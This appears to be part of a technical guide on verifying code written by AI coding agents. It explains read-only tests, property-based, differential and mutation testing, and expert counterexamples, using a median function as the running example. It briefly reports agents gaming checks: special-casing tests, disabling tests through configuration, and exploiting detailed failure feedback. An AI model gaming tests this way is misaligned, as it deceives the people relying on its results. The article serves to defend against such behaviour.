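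Tests stop providing independent evidence sooner when the agent sees more detailed results. An agent told only that its median function failed has to look for the cause, but one told that the failing test used a list of four numbers can work out the missing requirement. That detail is useful, but passing the same test afterwards is no longer independent evidence that the function is correct.

The same thing can happen to researchers. Yang and colleagues designed a rule that stops an agent once its tests have passed twice on the same patch. On the 712 runs they used to design the rule, it appeared to raise the success rate by 0.7 percentage points. On three later sets of runs, it lowered the rate by 1.0 to 1.7 points. Chance could explain differences this small, but we would also expect a drop when people choose a rule partly for its results on the first set.

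A held-out test is no longer independent once it has guided a revision. The team can then move it to the visible suite, where it still catches regressions, and write a replacement. A small final set that runs only once gives the least biased estimate of how well the code works.

### Test files the agent can't change

Protecting the tests takes much less work. The team can make the test files read-only, or have CI run a copy that the agent never touched. It also has to protect the settings that decide which tests run, because an agent can disable a test without editing it. In ImpossibleBench, read-only tests only slightly reduced agents' performance, but they didn't stop agents from special-casing the tests.

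Some tasks require changes to old tests. If a customer wants the median of an empty list to be zero instead of an error, a test that requires the error has to change. If the test files are locked, the agent can't finish that task alone, and it may write strange code to satisfy both the request and the old test. The agent needs a way to report the conflict, and a person needs to approve the edit. The agent can still be allowed to add new tests, since they don't weaken the existing ones.

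### Property-based testing and fuzzing

An ordinary test checks that one input produces the expected result. A property-based test states a rule that should hold for every valid input, and a tool generates hundreds of inputs to look for an exception. The test's author needs to choose a true rule that wrong programs are likely to break, but doesn't need to know the answer for each input.

The table shows four possible rules for the median function. Version A is correct, and version B always returns a single element from the middle of the sorted list.

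| Rule | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling the list doesn't change the result | Passes | Passes |
| Adding 10 to every number adds 10 to the result | Passes | Passes |
| Reversing the sign of every number reverses the sign of the result | Passes | Fails on [0, 1] |
| The result is always one of the numbers in the list | Fails on [0, 1] | Passes |

The first two rules are true, but both versions satisfy them on every list the tool could try. The third exposes the mistake in version B, which returns 1 for [0, 1] but 0 instead of −1 for [−1, 0]. The last rule is false, because the median of [0, 1] is 0.5. An agent that misread the requirement and expected version B's results would probably consider this rule obvious, and its test would reject the correct program and accept version B.

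When a property fails, most tools try to simplify the input that caused the failure. A list of 30 large numbers might shrink to [0, 1], which makes the cause much easier to see. In the compression experiment, agents that used proptest, a property-based testing library for Rust, scored above average, and this feature sometimes helped them. Agents told to use QuickCheck, an older library of the same kind, did worse and checked only one property in 63 of 160 runs. The differences between the two groups may be partly due to chance.

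Property-based tests take longer to run than single examples, and random inputs can make them flaky unless the tool records its seed. They can also reject correct code because of rounding. For example, adding 10 to two decimals before averaging them may give a different last digit than adding 10 to their average, so the comparison needs a small tolerance.

Fuzzing also runs a program on generated inputs, but it usually looks only for crashes and hangs. It is easy to set up because it requires almost no knowledge of the correct output. However, version B would pass, since it never crashes on a list of numbers. A fuzzer can also report a false alarm when a program correctly stops with an error on invalid input.

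Test inputs have to get past the program's first checks. Most agents in the compression experiment sent random bytes, which the program rejected as invalid, so their tests ran the same few lines again and again. Agents generated random data with a valid structure in only 10 of 160 runs. About half of those runs found real bugs, some hard to spot. That rate is promising, but ten runs is a small sample.

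### Differential testing

Another way to avoid writing expected results is to run two programs on the same inputs and investigate any difference, as Carlini did with GCC. Python's standard library has a median function, so a tester can compare an agent's version with it on thousands of lists. Version B would fail on the first list of even length with two different middle values.

Differential testing works best with a mature reference implementation that somebody else wrote. Agents in the compression experiment had to make their own second version, and none of them wrote two complete implementations. In 135 of 160 runs they did something that could count as differential testing, but usually on trivial parts. They also often wrote the same bug into both versions, so the two agreed and the test passed. The differential-testing prompt had the third-lowest score for correctness.

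A difference between the two programs doesn't show which one is wrong or whether the difference matters. For example, comparing printed text could falsely reject version D. People can also struggle to judge real differences, as they did with the 51 undecided patches in the PatchDiff study. Sorting through the differences is often most of the work, since running the second program usually takes little compute.

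### Mutation testing

Mutation testing checks whether the tests would detect a mistake, whereas the methods above test the program itself. A tool makes a small change to the program, such as replacing "less than" with "greater than" or deleting a line, and runs the suite on the altered copy, called a mutant. If at least one test fails, the mutant is "killed". If every test passes, the mutant has "survived", which reveals something that no test checks.

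Version A of the median function originally has two tests, on [3, 1, 2] and [5]. If the tool removes the branch that averages the two middle values of an even-length list, the mutant still returns 2 and 5, so it survives. This shows that the tests don't cover even-length lists, and someone adds a test that [1, 2, 3, 4] gives 2.5. The mutant returns 3 for that list, so the new test kills it.

Some mutants, called equivalent mutants, can't be killed because they behave exactly like the original. For example, if the tool changes version A to sort from largest to smallest, the middle values stay in the middle, so every median is the same. If a team requires agents to kill every mutant, an agent may write a test that checks the order of the sorted list inside the function. That test would wrongly fail version A if somebody later rewrote it to sort the other way.

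*Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (Otterson, 2026) measured how well a model can use surviving mutants to improve tests. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote five test suites for each of four Python modules. A second session of the same model then received the surviving mutants and wrote tests to kill them, for up to four rounds. These tests killed an average of 78% of the survivors, with a 95% interval of 59% to 94%.

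The interval is wide because the sample is small. Otterson also tried GPT-5.6 Terra as the second model, and it killed about 18 percentage points more of the survivors at less than a fifth of the cost. Most of that gap came from a single comparison, and part of it came from technical failures such as replies that were cut short. In an earlier analysis, the same kind of failure had produced an apparently overwhelming result before a review caught it. Otterson discloses that an AI assistant drafted the paper.

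The loop discards any new test that fails on the original program, since such a test would usually be wrong. That is sensible if the original is correct, as it may be for established modules. But when an agent has just written the code, the loop can discard the tests that expose its bugs. If the agent wrote version B, a correct test on [1, 2, 3, 4] would fail and be discarded. Version B also has no even-length branch for the tool to remove, so a suite that uses only odd-length lists could get a high mutation score even though version B is wrong. Mutation testing finds gaps in how the tests cover existing code, but it can't reveal a requirement that the agent left out of both the code and the tests.

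Mutation testing is also slow. If a suite takes two minutes and the tool makes 500 mutants, testing them one after another takes almost 17 hours. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) recommends the technique, especially when one agent writes both the code and the tests, but predicts that it will be the bottleneck in a thorough suite. Parallel runs can interfere with each other unless each has its own copy of the code. A team can save time by mutating only the lines that a change touches and running only the tests that execute those lines.

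A related approach is to write realistic mistakes by hand or have a model write them. Liu and colleagues used this approach when they added tests to reject plausible but wrong patches, and the added tests improved the models they trained.

### Recording an expert's counterexample

Some requirements are discovered only when someone who knows the subject sees a wrong result. Suppose a hospital uses the median function for waiting times, and a nurse notices that it reports zero on a day with no patients. The program met every written requirement, because nobody had specified what it should return for an empty list. If the correction is recorded only in a chat with the agent, the next agent can make the same mistake.

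Castle and Rubeck (2026), in *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches*, describe a way to make such corrections permanent:

1. An expert finds a wrong result and supplies the right one.
2. A person with authority over the rules decides whether the case exposes a missing or mistaken rule, or whether the program has merely broken a rule that already exists.
3. If a rule is missing or mistaken, the agent changes the written rules as well as the code, and the case can join the permanent tests.
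4. Before anyone shows the agent another case, the program must pass those tests, and a person or a model must separately compare its results with the written rules.

Code could pass a test that checks only the empty list by handling that input as a special case. The written rule, that the function must report "no data" when there are no valid values, also covers a day on which every waiting time is missing.

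Castle and Rubeck tried this with GPT-5.4-mini on a small demonstration program. Eight of 14 prepared cases exposed missing or mistaken rules. They then took three versions of the program that all passed those eight cases and tested them on 21 others the agent had not seen. A version built by replaying the examples passed 14, the version the process had produced passed 16, and one rebuilt from scratch using the written rules passed 17. This was a single run with one model, and a difference of two or three cases could easily be chance.

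The process takes an expert's time for each correction, so it suits rules that matter for years more than details that change every month. It can also build an expert's mistake into the tests. If the nurse was wrong about the empty day, the test will reject correct programs until someone overturns the decision, which is easier if the record includes who approved it and why.
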